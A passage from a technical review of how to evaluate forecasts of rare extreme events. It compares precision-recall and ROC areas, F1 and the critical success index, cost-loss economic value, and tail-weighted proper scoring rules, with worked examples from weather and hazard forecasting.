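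These results are good evidence against selecting predictors by total error, but weak evidence that α* is better than the closest alternatives, since using F1 or V led to nearly the same wave predictor and using F1 led to the same Fourier coefficient. Guth and Sapsis also claim that α* is easier to optimise than F1, which would help in training a predictor but doesn't show which finished predictor is better. Later work on turbulent flows, including that of Rudy and Sapsis, has continued to use α(ω).

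### Areas that cannot be compared

An α of 0.30 is excellent at an event rate of 0.1% and no better than chance at 30%. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, gives the exact dependence. Let the false-positive rate (FPR) be the share of non-events that draw a warning. Then

precision = recall / (recall + FPR × (1 − ω)/ω).

Suppose a detector catches 80% of events and gives false warnings in 5% of the other cases. With these rates fixed, its precision falls as events become rarer, from 0.94 when events make up half of all cases to 0.64 at 10%, 0.14 at 1% and 0.016 at 0.1%.

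Evaluators change that mix whenever they discard quiet cases to save computing time. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, calculated how much this can add. Even the worst possible ranking, with every non-event above every event, has an area of

α_min = 1 + (1 − ω) ln(1 − ω) / ω.

This floor is only 0.005 at an event rate of 1% but 0.31 at 50%, so balancing the test set raises the lowest possible score by about 0.3 with the same model. Boyd and colleagues suggest rescaling the area so that the worst ranking scores 0 and the best scores 1. This reduces the effect of the event rate but doesn't eliminate it, because the score of an uninformed ranking still varies with that rate.

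*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) recommends a more direct remedy, which is to use a test set large enough to estimate recall and the false-positive rate well, then compute precision from them at any event rate of interest. This works when the proportion of events changes but the events themselves stay the same. Raising the event threshold from a 50-knot wind to a 70-knot wind changes which cases count as events, so the evaluator has to measure both rates again.

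Another error comes from joining the points of the curve with straight lines. Between two warning thresholds, hits and false alarms can increase in proportion to each other, but precision, the share of warnings that are hits, doesn't change in a straight line. *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006) describes a data set with 433 events and 56,164 non-events. A model correctly identifies 2% of the events with no false alarms but can't rank the remaining cases. Drawing a straight line from that point to the end of the curve gives an area of 0.50, while interpolating the counts and then computing precision gives 0.031. The mistake is most likely when a model gives many cases the same output, as a rainfall model does when it forecasts zero on most days.

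Flach and Kull, in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, object to the area itself. It takes an arithmetic mean of precisions, whereas F1 uses a harmonic mean. They replace both axes with rescaled versions:

precision gain = (precision − ω) / ((1 − ω) × precision)

recall gain = (recall − ω) / ((1 − ω) × recall)

Each gain is 0 when the original precision or recall equals ω, and 1 when it equals 1. Straight-line interpolation is correct on these axes, and the area under the new curve is directly related to an average of F1, rescaled in the same way, over a range of warning thresholds. Flach and Kull ranked 30 models on each of 886 classification tasks. In 24% of the tasks, the model with the largest area under the old curve was not the one with the largest area under the new curve.

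For rare events, though, the new axes stretch out the range of very low recall and compress differences in precision. At an event rate of 1%, a recall gain of 0.5 corresponds to a recall of just under 2%, so half of the horizontal axis covers warning thresholds at which the model misses more than 98% of events. Raising precision from 10% to 50% is a large improvement for anyone who has to respond to the warnings, but it raises precision gain only from 0.91 to 0.99. The link with F1 is mathematically sound, but the average includes many thresholds that no operator would choose.

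### Precision-recall area or ROC area

The main alternative is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate over the same range of warning thresholds. The area under the curve is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen event a higher output than a randomly chosen non-event. An uninformed ranking scores 0.5 at every event rate.

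Many researchers believe that ROC area is unsuitable for rare events. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that readers mistake a low false-positive rate for reliable warnings. Finley's tornado forecasts had a false-positive rate of only 2.6%, but 72% of his warnings were false, which precision shows directly. Guth and Sapsis chose the precision-recall curve for similar reasons, citing reviews that found it better at distinguishing classifiers when events are rare.

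That argument is about how people read a score, and it doesn't establish which model is better. Davis and Goadrich proved that on a given data set, one model's curve lies on or above another's everywhere in the ROC plot if and only if it does so in the precision-recall plot. Two models can therefore rank differently on the two areas only if their curves cross.

When two models' curves cross, ROC area and precision-recall area can disagree widely about which model is better. In an example by Davis and Goadrich with 20 events and 2,000 non-events, one model ranks over half of the events near the top of its list and the rest poorly. It has a ROC area of 0.813 and a precision-recall area of 0.514. A second model has a higher ROC area, 0.875, but a precision-recall area of only 0.038. An emergency service that can respond to only a dozen warnings needs the first model. The second may suit a user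 who must catch nearly every event and can tolerate many false alarms.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, derive the difference in weighting. Let t be the output for a randomly chosen event, FPR(t) the false-positive rate with the warning threshold at t, and W(t) the share of all cases with outputs above t. Then

ROC area = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

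precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − ω) · E[FPR(t) / W(t)].

Dividing by W(t) gives more weight to false alarms near the top of the list, where there are few warnings. In a list of 10,000 cases with 100 events, swapping an event with the non-event just above it always adds about 0.000001 to the ROC area. The gain in average precision depends on where the swap happens. It is 0.005 if the first event moves from second place to first, but 0.0000005, a ten-thousandth as much, if the 50th event moves from place 1,001 to place 1,000.

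McDermott and colleagues state as a theorem that a swap higher in the list always adds more to the precision-recall area. This is slightly too strong, because the gain also depends on the precision at that point. If a list starts with nine non-events, then eleven events, then a non-event and an event, swapping cases 21 and 22 adds more than twice as much as swapping cases 9 and 10. The claim does hold whenever precision falls steadily down the list, as it roughly does for most useful models.

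From this weighting they conclude that rarity should not decide which area to use. They recommend precision-recall area when false alarms are a serious problem and only the top of the list will be used, as in choosing molecules for costly laboratory tests. They recommend ROC area when misses are a serious problem, as in early cancer screening, or when nobody yet knows how the model will be used. In the literature they found 424 papers asserting that precision-recall area is better for imbalanced data, 167 of them without a citation. The most common citation was to Davis and Goadrich, who recommend the precision-recall curve for such data but never claim that its area is the better score.

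The correction is sound, but rarity matters more than McDermott and colleagues allow. Suppose a user will accept at most ten false alarms per event. At an event rate of 10%, any false-positive rate satisfies that limit. At 0.1%, the false-positive rate has to stay below about 1%, so 99% of the horizontal axis of the ROC plot covers thresholds that this user would never choose. Two models can differ greatly within the remaining 1% and still have almost equal ROC areas. Even when misses are very harmful, the user also needs to know how many more false alarms would come with each extra hit. Saito and Rehmsmeier discuss one remedy, the concentrated ROC curve, which stretches the part of the axis where the false-positive rate is low.

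Precision-recall area has a further drawback when events are more common in some groups than in others. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with event rates of 5% and 1%, and repeatedly chose the change to the ranking that most improved either precision-recall area or ROC area. Choosing by precision-recall area mainly helped the group with more events, and in one version of the experiment it worsened the other group's ranking. Choosing by ROC area improved the ranking in both groups. On real data sets, the effect was mixed when the groups' event rates were similar and grew with the gap between them. The same problem could arise when a weather model is scored on a single wind threshold for a whole country, because most of the events occur on windy coasts. Setting a separate threshold for each place, as Collard and colleagues do for heat, makes the event rates roughly equal.

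Researchers still disagree about using ROC curves for rare events. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, also defend the ROC curve and attribute the case against it to a misinterpretation of how it differs from the precision-recall curve. *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) calls the continued preference for precision-recall curves somewhat surprising. It recommends plotting recall against the share of warnings that are false, alongside the ROC curve, for several event rates. But *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide to choosing metrics, warns that ROC area can be deceptive when events are scarce. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects ROC area because even a small false-positive rate can mean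 many false alarms. It prefers an area computed from the highest recall a model can reach while keeping the share of warnings that are false below a set limit.

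## Judging a model by its warnings at the same threshold

Ranking measures show how well a model can warn of extreme events if someone finds the right threshold for it, but many users never do. Suppose a city plans to open cooling centres when the forecast reaches 41 degrees. Officials will take the forecast at face value, because they have no reason to suspect that this particular model's 38 means 41. If the model forecasts 38 on a day that reaches 41, the centres will stay closed, even if the model ranks the days perfectly.

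The operator could correct the scale first, but that requires a record of the same model's forecasts with enough extremes to show where the threshold belongs. A one-in-a-thousand day comes about once every three years at any one place, and a weather service may well upgrade its model sooner than that. The correction also has to hold at every level in use, since a hospital may act at 35 degrees, a railway at 38 and the city at 41. Computer models of floods or electricity demand take the forecast values as inputs and have no warning threshold to move.

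### The F1 score at matched thresholds

Rudy and Sapsis turn this view into a measure by using one threshold for both the truth and the forecast:

F1(ω) = the F1 score when events are y ≥ a and warnings are ŷ ≥ a, with a = F⁻¹(1 − ω).

They report it alongside α(ω) because α(ω) gives a model no credit for having the right scale.

For the Gaussian forecasts with a correlation of 0.8 and an event rate of 1%, the realistic and damped versions both have an α of 0.34, but at matched thresholds the realistic version has an F1 of 0.38 and the damped version has 0.20. The river model that halves every water level has an F1 of almost 0 despite its perfect ranking.

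F1 still measures performance at only one threshold. If that threshold is 41 degrees, forecasts of 42 and 60 count equally as warnings, and on a day that reaches 41.1, forecasts of 40.9 and 25 count equally as misses.

### The critical success index

Meteorologists more often report Gilbert's threat score, now usually called the critical success index (CSI). It differs from F1 only in counting the hits once instead of twice, above and below the line:

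CSI = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms) = F1 / (2 − F1).

Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020), in *F∗: An Interpretable Transformation of the F-measure*, recommend F∗ over F1 because it has a plain meaning. F∗ is the share of cases that were both events and drew a warning, out of all cases that were either. F1 is an average of two proportions with different denominators and can't be interpreted this way. Both scores rank models in the same order.

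Neither F1 nor CSI uses the correct negatives. Hand and colleagues consider this appropriate in fraud detection, where the number of legitimate transactions that nobody flagged may be huge, but not in medical diagnosis, where correctly clearing a healthy patient can matter too. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, object instead that the two scores do not correct for hits that occur by chance. A forecaster who always warns gets an F1 of 2ω/(1 + ω), where ω is the proportion of cases that are events. This is 0.67 when half of all cases are events, 0.18 at 10% and 0.02 at 1%. An F1 of 0.3 is therefore worse than always warning when half of all cases are events, but far better when only 1% are.

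This is a good reason not to compare F1 across event rates, but it matters little when the models share one test set of rare events. EUMeTrain's *Critical Success Index (CSI) or Threat Score (TS), and Equitable Threat Score* describes the equitable threat score, which subtracts the hits expected by chance from both the numerator and the denominator of the CSI. Only 1.8 of Finley's 28 hits would be expected by chance, so the correction barely lowers his score.

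### What a miss costs

A more serious difficulty is that F1 gives misses and false alarms unequal weight when a forecaster is deciding whether to warn, even though each appears once in its denominator.

The standard way to price the two errors is the cost-loss model, which Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces back to the early twentieth century. A user can pay C to protect against an event. If the user doesn't pay and the event happens, the user loses L, a loss that protection would have avoided. Suppose the probability of the event is p. Protecting costs C whatever happens, and not protecting costs pL on average, so the user should protect when

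p > C/L.

A false alarm wastes C, the cost of protection. A miss wastes only L − C, where L is the loss from an unprotected event, because even a perfect forecast would have meant paying for protection. One miss is therefore as bad as (L − C)/C false alarms, or three if the cost-loss ratio C/L is 25%.

Richardson lists cost-loss ratios from studies of real decisions: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. At 0.125, a road authority should accept up to seven false alarms for each miss it avoids. A raisin grower at 0.03 should accept about 32.

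### The price implied by F1

Now suppose that a forecaster wants the highest possible F1 and knows the probability of an event in each case. Write F1 as

F1 = 2 × hits / (warnings + events).

F1 is twice the number of correct warnings divided by the number of warnings plus the number of events. The number of events is fixed, so one more warning, in a case where the event has probability p, adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if 2p is larger than the current F1. F1 is therefore highest when the forecaster adds warnings, most likely cases first, until p falls to half the F1 achieved. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) prove in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that, with calibrated probabilities, the best rule is to warn when p is at least half of the best attainable F1.

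If the best attainable F1 is 0.5, a forecaster maximising F1 should warn when the event's probability is at least 25%. A user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.25 would use the same threshold, so maximising F1 here counts one miss as heavily as three false alarms. In general, a miss counts as much as (2 − F1)/F1 false alarms, which equals 1/CSI.

| Best attainable F1 | CSI | Warn when the probability exceeds | False alarms per miss |
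|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 45% | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 25% | 3 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 10% | 9 |
| 0.05 | 0.026 | 2.5% | 39 |

This table contains nothing about the user. F1 gives misses less weight when the model is better, although a flood does the same damage whoever forecasts it. The threshold also never rises above 50%, so F1 can't represent a user for whom protection costs more than half of the possible loss. The real users in Richardson's list have ratios of 0.01 to 0.125, and F1 matches those ratios only when the best attainable score is between 0.02 and 0.25, which means the forecasts are poor.

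Maximising F1 can lead a warning service to require less confidence for early warnings than for later ones. Suppose the best F1 is 0.6 for tomorrow's storms and 0.2 for next week's. A forecaster maximising F1 will warn at a probability of 30% for tomorrow and 10% for next week. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths, 2021) points out that a public service may have good reason to do the opposite and require more confidence for early warnings. It credits the corresponding rule for CSI to Mason (1989).

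Lipton and colleagues describe two further consequences. First, whether to warn in one case depends on the other cases in the test. An event with a probability of 10% deserves a warning if it is the most likely in the set, but not if all the others have a probability of 50%, because the best F1 is then about 0.67 and the threshold is 33%. Second, a forecaster with no information should warn every time.

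They ran into this second problem when they assigned 26,853 subject labels to biomedical articles and tried to maximise the F1 averaged over labels. For some rare labels the system had almost no useful signal, so the best threshold was close to zero. As a result, the system attached several of these labels, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles.

Other scores built from the four counts also imply a relative weight for misses and false alarms. Maximising accuracy means warning whenever the probability exceeds 50%, which weights the two errors equally. Maximising Peirce's score means warning whenever the probability exceeds the event rate, so at an event rate of 1%, one miss counts as much as 99 false alarms. Ebert and Milne argue that Peirce's is the only adequate skill score for rare and severe events, but Taggart and colleagues reject it for many warning services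 because so many false alarms could erode public trust. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) analyses a score equal to half the product of precision and recall. The best threshold for this score is half the precision achieved, so its relative weight also depends on the forecaster's performance.

Rudy and Sapsis use F1 to compare finished models and don't tune any threshold. The comparison still favours models whose outputs happen to cross the event threshold at the probability cutoff that maximizes F1.

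### Which 41 degrees?

The slogan that 41 degrees should mean 41 degrees is ambiguous when the weather is uncertain, because a forecaster who gives a single number could report the mean, the median, or a high value that the temperature will probably stay below. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs, 2015) shows which number suits which user. A user who can pay C to prevent a loss of L should act exactly when a reliable forecast of the quantile at level 1 − C/L exceeds the event threshold.

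A user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1 needs the 90th percentile of the possible temperatures, because when that percentile reaches 41 degrees, the chance of exceeding 41 is 10% and protection is just worth its cost. A user with a ratio of 0.5 needs the median. Using the same threshold for the forecast and the event is right for both users, but they need different forecasts. By the same reasoning, a forecaster who expects a best F1 of 0.5 should report the 75th percentile.

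This explains the low F1 of the damped Gaussian forecast. That forecast is the conditional mean, which for a normal distribution is also the median, so it crosses the event threshold when the chance of an event reaches 50%. The realistic forecast crosses the threshold when the chance reaches 22%. The best attainable F1 in this example, about 0.38, requires warning when the chance reaches 19%, so the realistic forecast warns at close to the best point for F1.

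Whether it is the better forecast depends on who is using it. Relative economic value measures the saving that a forecast brings, as a share of the saving from perfect forecasts:

V = (E₀ − E) / (E₀ − E₁).

Here E is the user's average expense with the forecast, C times the share of cases with a warning plus L times the share that are misses. E₁ = ωC is the expense with perfect forecasts. E₀ is the smaller of C, the expense of always protecting, and ωL, the expense of never protecting. The next table applies the formula to the Gaussian example at an event rate of 1%.

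| Warning rule | F1 | V at C/L = 0.05 | V at C/L = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damped forecast, matched thresholds (warns above 50%) | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Realistic forecast, matched thresholds (warns above 22%) | 0.38 | 0.34 | −0.25 |
| Either forecast, warning threshold lowered (warns above 5%) | 0.26 | 0.55 | −3.2 |

The realistic forecast has the higher F1 at matched thresholds, but neither user would choose it. The user with cheap protection gains most from a rule that warns nearly five times as often as events occur. The user with expensive protection would lose money by following the realistic forecast, and does slightly better with the damped forecast than with none.

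### Letting the user set the price

The simplest repair is a weighted version of F1, in which a larger β makes misses count for more:

F_β = (1 + β²) × hits / ((1 + β²) × hits + β² × misses + false alarms).

For F_β, the argument about adding one more warning gives a threshold of F_β/(1 + β²), where F_β is the best score. With β = 2 and a best score of 0.5, the forecaster should warn at a probability of 10%, which treats a miss as equal to nine false alarms. If a better model raises the best score to 0.8, the threshold rises to 16% and a miss equals about five false alarms. The user can choose β to move this ratio in the right direction, but the ratio still changes with the best score.

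Reporting precision and recall separately avoids fixing the relative weight of misses and false alarms, unless someone sets targets for them. Taggart and colleagues describe the Australian Bureau of Meteorology's annual targets for fire weather warnings, which require a recall of at least 0.7 and no more than 40% of warnings to be false. Late in the year, a forecaster who is comfortably above the recall target but has too many false alarms would have the best chance of meeting both targets by warning only when dangerous conditions are almost certain.

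Their own scores fix the penalties for misses and false alarms in advance. If a service sets the penalty at 0.7 for a miss and 0.3 for a false alarm, its best policy is to warn whenever the forecast probability exceeds 30%, however good the forecasts are. The scores extend to several levels of warning, and one version reduces the penalty for near misses, so that 40.9 degrees no longer counts the same as 25. These scores are the best choice for a service that can specify its penalties. Where users differ too much for a single set of penalties, the evaluator can plot relative economic value against the cost-loss ratio, and each user can read off the value at their own ratio.

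Such curves show that a forecast can be useful over only a limited range of ratios. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), a single forecast of unusually warm conditions one day ahead has value for ratios between 0.06 and 0.56, while an ensemble, which gives a probability, has value from 0.01 to 0.71. The range can also shrink as events become more severe. *Beyond Mean Solar Wind Conditions* (2026) compares two models of geomagnetic activity. As the event threshold rises, the basic model stops being useful to more of the users with high ratios, but a model that includes solar wind turbulence stays useful over roughly the same range.

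When the curves of two models cross, neither model is better for every user. Olivetti, Messori and colleagues (2026) found this in *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes*, a comparison of two European forecasting systems. In some southern European cities, the physics-based system is better when protection is cheap because it catches more events, while the AI system is better when protection costs more because it raises fewer false alarms.

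Value curves can hide badly scaled probabilities, which matters when comparing models at the same threshold. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which evaluates forecasts of extreme rain, tries every available probability threshold for each cost-loss ratio and reports the highest value found, so bad scaling doesn't lower the result. A user who knew the best threshold beforehand could gain that much, but one who takes the probabilities at face value may gain much less. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) makes a related criticism, that relative economic value ignores whether the costs a user expects match the costs that follow.

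An evaluator who needs one number can average over users. Richardson notes that the Brier skill score, based on the squared error of the forecast probabilities, equals the overall value for users whose ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) favours the Brier score or the logarithmic loss when the threshold is uncertain, and finds that papers at three machine-learning conferences mostly use fixed thresholds or score only the top of the list. But an even spread poorly describes people who prepare for rare events. For forecasts of more than 20 mm of rain in a day, with an event rate of 2%, Richardson reports a Brier skill score of 0.06, although the users who benefited most got about 60% of the value of perfect forecasts.

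All of these calculations minimise average expense, but a user may be more worried about a very large loss. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, considers a hazard that occurs on one day in 30, with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1. Warning on 8% of the harmless days minimises the average monthly loss, but minimising a high quantile of that loss requires warning on 23% of them. A small grower who could be bankrupted by one bad month should therefore accept many more false alarms than would minimise the average loss.

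### Choosing the event threshold

To match thresholds, the evaluator must also choose a. If users act at 41 degrees, the forecasts should be tested at 41 degrees. If they act at many levels, a curve of F1(ω) over a range of event rates, as Rudy and Sapsis draw it, is safer than any single point. The choice is harder for a service that wants to warn of harm, because it has to decide how extreme the weather must be to justify a warning.

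Liu, Boy and Makkonen (2026), in *TailWeather*, looked for such levels in a global data set of five hazards. They gave each day and grid cell over land an intensity score between 0 and 1, then compared the scores with disaster records from 1996 to 2023. A day with a score above the threshold counted as a warning, and a recorded impact counted as an event. The table gives the threshold with the highest F1 for each hazard. The last two columns are calculated from their precision, recall and impact rates.

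| Hazard | Best threshold | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 if every day is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 0.99 | 0.96% | 1.8% | 0.012 | 0.002 |
| Cold | 0.975 | 0.45% | 2.3% | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| Wind | 0.975 | 1.1% | 4.7% | 0.018 | 0.015 |
| Heavy precipitation | 0.70 | 4.1% | 19.1% | 0.067 | 0.030 |
| Drought | 0.40 | 5.8% | 19.9% | 0.090 | 0.068 |

The thresholds, which range from 0.40 to 0.99, can't be compared directly because the scores use different scales. For heat, 0.99 is a percentile of the local climate. For heavy precipitation, 0.70 is a percentile among wet days only. The drought score is a rescaled rainfall index, and 0.40 corresponds to roughly the driest 12% of three-month periods, which would be a threshold of about 0.88 on a percentile scale.

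The thresholds also reflect how common recorded impacts are. Heat impacts are recorded in 0.1% of days and cells, and drought impacts in 3.5%. A loose threshold for heat would produce far more warnings than events, which would lower F1. For all five hazards, a recorded impact becomes more likely as the score rises, so the thresholds don't mean that mild droughts are as harmful as severe ones.

Because the F1 scores at these thresholds are so low, one missed impact counts as much in F1 as about 160 false alarms for heat and 21 for drought. For wind and drought, the best threshold scores barely higher than flagging every day. Some of the false alarms may be real disasters that nobody recorded, as with Finley's tornadoes. On 39% of the world's land, the records are too sparse to assess any of the five hazards.

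Liu and colleagues chose each threshold on the same data they used to score it, and they warn that the results need an independent test. F1 is especially prone to error when thresholds are chosen this way. Lipton and colleagues show that, even when a score carries no information, a very high threshold can get the best F1 by chance until the number of independent cases reaches about 1/ω², where ω is the event rate. For heat impacts that is about a million cases, and neighbouring grid cells on consecutive days are far from independent. A service that uses F1 to choose its threshold should do so on one set of years and test the threshold on another.

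## Judging the whole forecast with scores weighted towards the tail

A full probability distribution can serve users with different costs, because each can read off the percentile that suits them. Some evaluators therefore want to score the whole distribution while giving most of the weight to the extremes, but the most natural way to do this is badly flawed.

### The forecaster's dilemma

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that when events are hard to predict, even the best possible forecaster can fail a test that compares forecasts only on the extreme events that occurred. The public often judges forecasters this way after crashes and floods. After the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people, an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter, in a trial over the failure to warn the public. Italy's Supreme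 Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

In their simulation, each outcome y is the sum of a predictable part μ, with variance 1/3, and unpredictable noise, with variance 2/3. The perfect forecaster knows μ and forecasts it. The unconditional forecaster knows only the long-run average, 0, and always forecasts that. The extremist also knows μ but always forecasts μ + 2.5. The table gives their mean squared errors over all 10,000 cases and over the top 5%, those with outcomes above 1.64.

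| Forecaster | Forecast | Squared error, all cases | Squared error, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | μ | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0 | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | μ + 2.5 | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is ten times worse than the perfect forecaster overall but better on the extreme outcomes. An outcome of 2 usually comes from a moderately high μ and large positive noise, and μ averages only 0.67 in these cases. The perfect forecast is therefore 1.33 too low on average, and the extremist's is 1.17 too high. The extremist had no information about the noise, and does better because the evaluator selected the cases in which it was large and positive.

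Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. If evaluators look only at catastrophes that happened, always predicting a catastrophe becomes a good strategy. The effect depends on how predictable the outcome is. When Lerch and colleagues made the noise small enough, the perfect forecaster also scored best on the extremes.

Selecting cases by the forecasts instead of the outcomes creates other loopholes. In *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, Taggart (2021) imagines an agency comparing how well two systems, A and B, forecast heavy rain, where B's developers see A's forecast before issuing their own. If a case counts whenever either forecast reaches 20 mm, B's developers can add cases they are likely to win by forecasting exactly 20 mm whenever they expect that to beat A's forecast. If a case counts only when A's forecast reaches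 20 mm, A's developers can avoid the comparison by never forecasting more than 19.9 mm.

### Why weighting by the outcome fails

Let S(F, y) be the penalty for issuing the distribution F when the outcome is y. The score S is proper if a forecaster who believes that outcomes follow a distribution G can't expect a lower penalty from reporting anything else:

E_G[S(G, Y)] ≤ E_G[S(F, Y)] for every F.

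A scoring rule is strictly proper if only the true distribution G minimises the expected penalty. The equivalent property for point forecasts is consistency. A scoring function is consistent for the mean if reporting the mean minimises the expected penalty. Squared error is consistent for the mean, and absolute error for the median.

Now multiply a proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome. If g is the true density, the expected penalty becomes

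∫ w(y) g(y) S(F, y) dy.

Apart from a constant factor, this is the expected penalty in a world where outcomes have the density

f*(y) = w(y) g(y) / ∫ w(z) g(z) dz.

Because S is proper, the best report is f*, the true density multiplied by the weight and rescaled. Scoring only the extremes means setting w to 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. f* then puts no probability below the threshold, so a forecaster who believes that the chance of a flood is 2% gets the best expected score by reporting 100%.

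Gentler weights have the same fault. In *Improving Probabilistic Forecasts of Extreme Wind Speeds*, Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2025) trained a statistical model to correct wind forecasts at 124 British stations, using a loss whose weight rose exponentially with the observed wind speed up to a cap. Tested only on winds above the 90th percentile, the model scored 26% better than one trained without the weight. But over all cases it predicted such winds far too often, and the squared error of its probabilities for exceeding that percentile was 18% higher.

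### Weighting the levels instead

The remedy is to attach the weight to something that doesn't depend on what happened. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) makes this possible because it grades a forecast at every level z that the outcome might have reached:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the actual outcome y was at most z and 0 otherwise. The score is in the units of y, and lower is better. For a forecast that puts all its probability on one value, the score equals the absolute error.

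The threshold-weighted CRPS, which Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, used to compare forecasts in regions of interest, counts only the levels above a threshold t:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ₜ^∞ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

It stays proper because the forecaster's best report is the same at every level. If outcomes follow G, the expected penalty at level z is

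(F(z) − G(z))² + G(z)(1 − G(z)).

The forecast affects only the first term, which is zero when F(z) = G(z). Giving some levels more weight, or none, can't make any other report better. The score still includes every case, even those without an event.

Suppose the event threshold is 50 knots and each forecaster lists five equally likely wind speeds. Forecaster A gives 40, 44, 48, 54 and 60 knots, which is a 40% chance of a storm. The wind reaches only 45 knots, so the probability above 50 was a partial false alarm. A gave a 40% chance of exceeding each level between 50 and 54 knots, and a 20% chance for each level between 54 and 60. The penalty is

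0.4² × 4 + 0.2² × 6 = 0.88 knots.

If the wind had reached 58 knots, the penalty at each level below 58 would have been the squared probability of not exceeding it. There would also have been a small penalty for the 20% chance of exceeding the levels between 58 and 60:

0.6² × 4 + 0.8² × 4 + 0.2² × 2 = 4.08 knots.

The table adds forecaster B, who raises all of A's speeds by 12 knots, and forecaster C, who lists only speeds below 50.

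| Forecaster | Score if wind reaches 45 | Score if wind reaches 58 | Average if 58 follows 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 | 4.08 | 2.16 |
| B | 7.20 | 2.40 | 5.28 |
| C | 0 | 8.00 | 3.20 |

An evaluator who looked only at the storms would choose B. When all cases count, A is best if storms follow as often as A predicts. B would beat A only if a storm followed more than 79% of the time.

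Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel (2022), in *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores*, describe an equivalent calculation that is easier to program. Replace every value below t, in both the forecast and the outcome, with t itself, and then compute the ordinary CRPS. For a list of M equally likely values x₁ to x_M this gives

twCRPS = (1/M) Σᵢ |v(xᵢ) − v(y)| − (1/2M²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |v(xᵢ) − v(xⱼ)|,

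where v(x) is the larger of x and t. Forecaster A's speeds become 50, 50, 50, 54 and 60, the 45-knot outcome becomes 50, and the formula gives 2.80 − 1.92 = 0.88 as before.

### The censored likelihood score

The other common proper score is the logarithmic score, −log f(y), where f is the forecast density. It penalises a forecast for giving a low density to the value that occurred. Cees Diks and colleagues adapted it to the tail in 2011. Their censored likelihood score is

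- −log f(y) if y is at or above the threshold t
- −log F(t) if y is below t.

On a calm day, the score depends only on the total probability that the forecast placed below the threshold t. A forecast that gave a 40% chance of an event receives a penalty of 0.51, and one that gave a 2% chance receives a penalty of 0.02. The score stays proper because it is the ordinary logarithmic score with all outcomes below t grouped into a single category.

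*Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) separates two questions in tail forecasting: whether the outcome exceeds the threshold and, if so, by how much. For an outcome above t, the censored likelihood score splits in the same way:

−log f(y) = −log(1 − F(t)) − log[f(y) / (1 − F(t))].

Both parts matter, because the second part alone measures only the shape of the tail. Diks and colleagues also proposed a conditional likelihood score, which keeps only that part and gives every calm day a score of zero. This score is proper, but a forecaster who claims every day that an extreme is certain still gets the best possible expected score if the relative probabilities above the threshold are right.

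de Punder, Diks and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, extend the device of merging all uninteresting outcomes into one category to other strictly proper scores. It is also useful when the evaluator has to stop watching before every event has happened. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) considers 10,000 simulated forecasts of when an event will occur, of which only about 21% can be checked against an event after four months. Scoring just those cases would recreate the forecaster's dilemma, so the paper scores all of them, with "later than four months" as one category.

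Lerch and colleagues applied both tail scores to their three forecasters, who now issued full normal distributions. The threshold is again 1.64.

| Forecaster | CRPS, top 5% only | Threshold-weighted CRPS | Log score, top 5% only | Censored likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.96 | 0.018 | 2.30 | 0.164 |
| Unconditional | 1.48 | 0.019 | 3.03 | 0.204 |
| Extremist | 0.79 | 0.575 | 1.88 | 2.205 |

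Both weighted scores rank the perfect forecaster first and the extremist last by a wide margin. The gap between the perfect and unconditional forecasters is much narrower, especially on the threshold-weighted CRPS, even though the perfect forecaster knows μ and the unconditional forecaster has no information about the individual case. Gross exaggeration is easy to detect with these scores, but separating two honest forecasters takes far more data.

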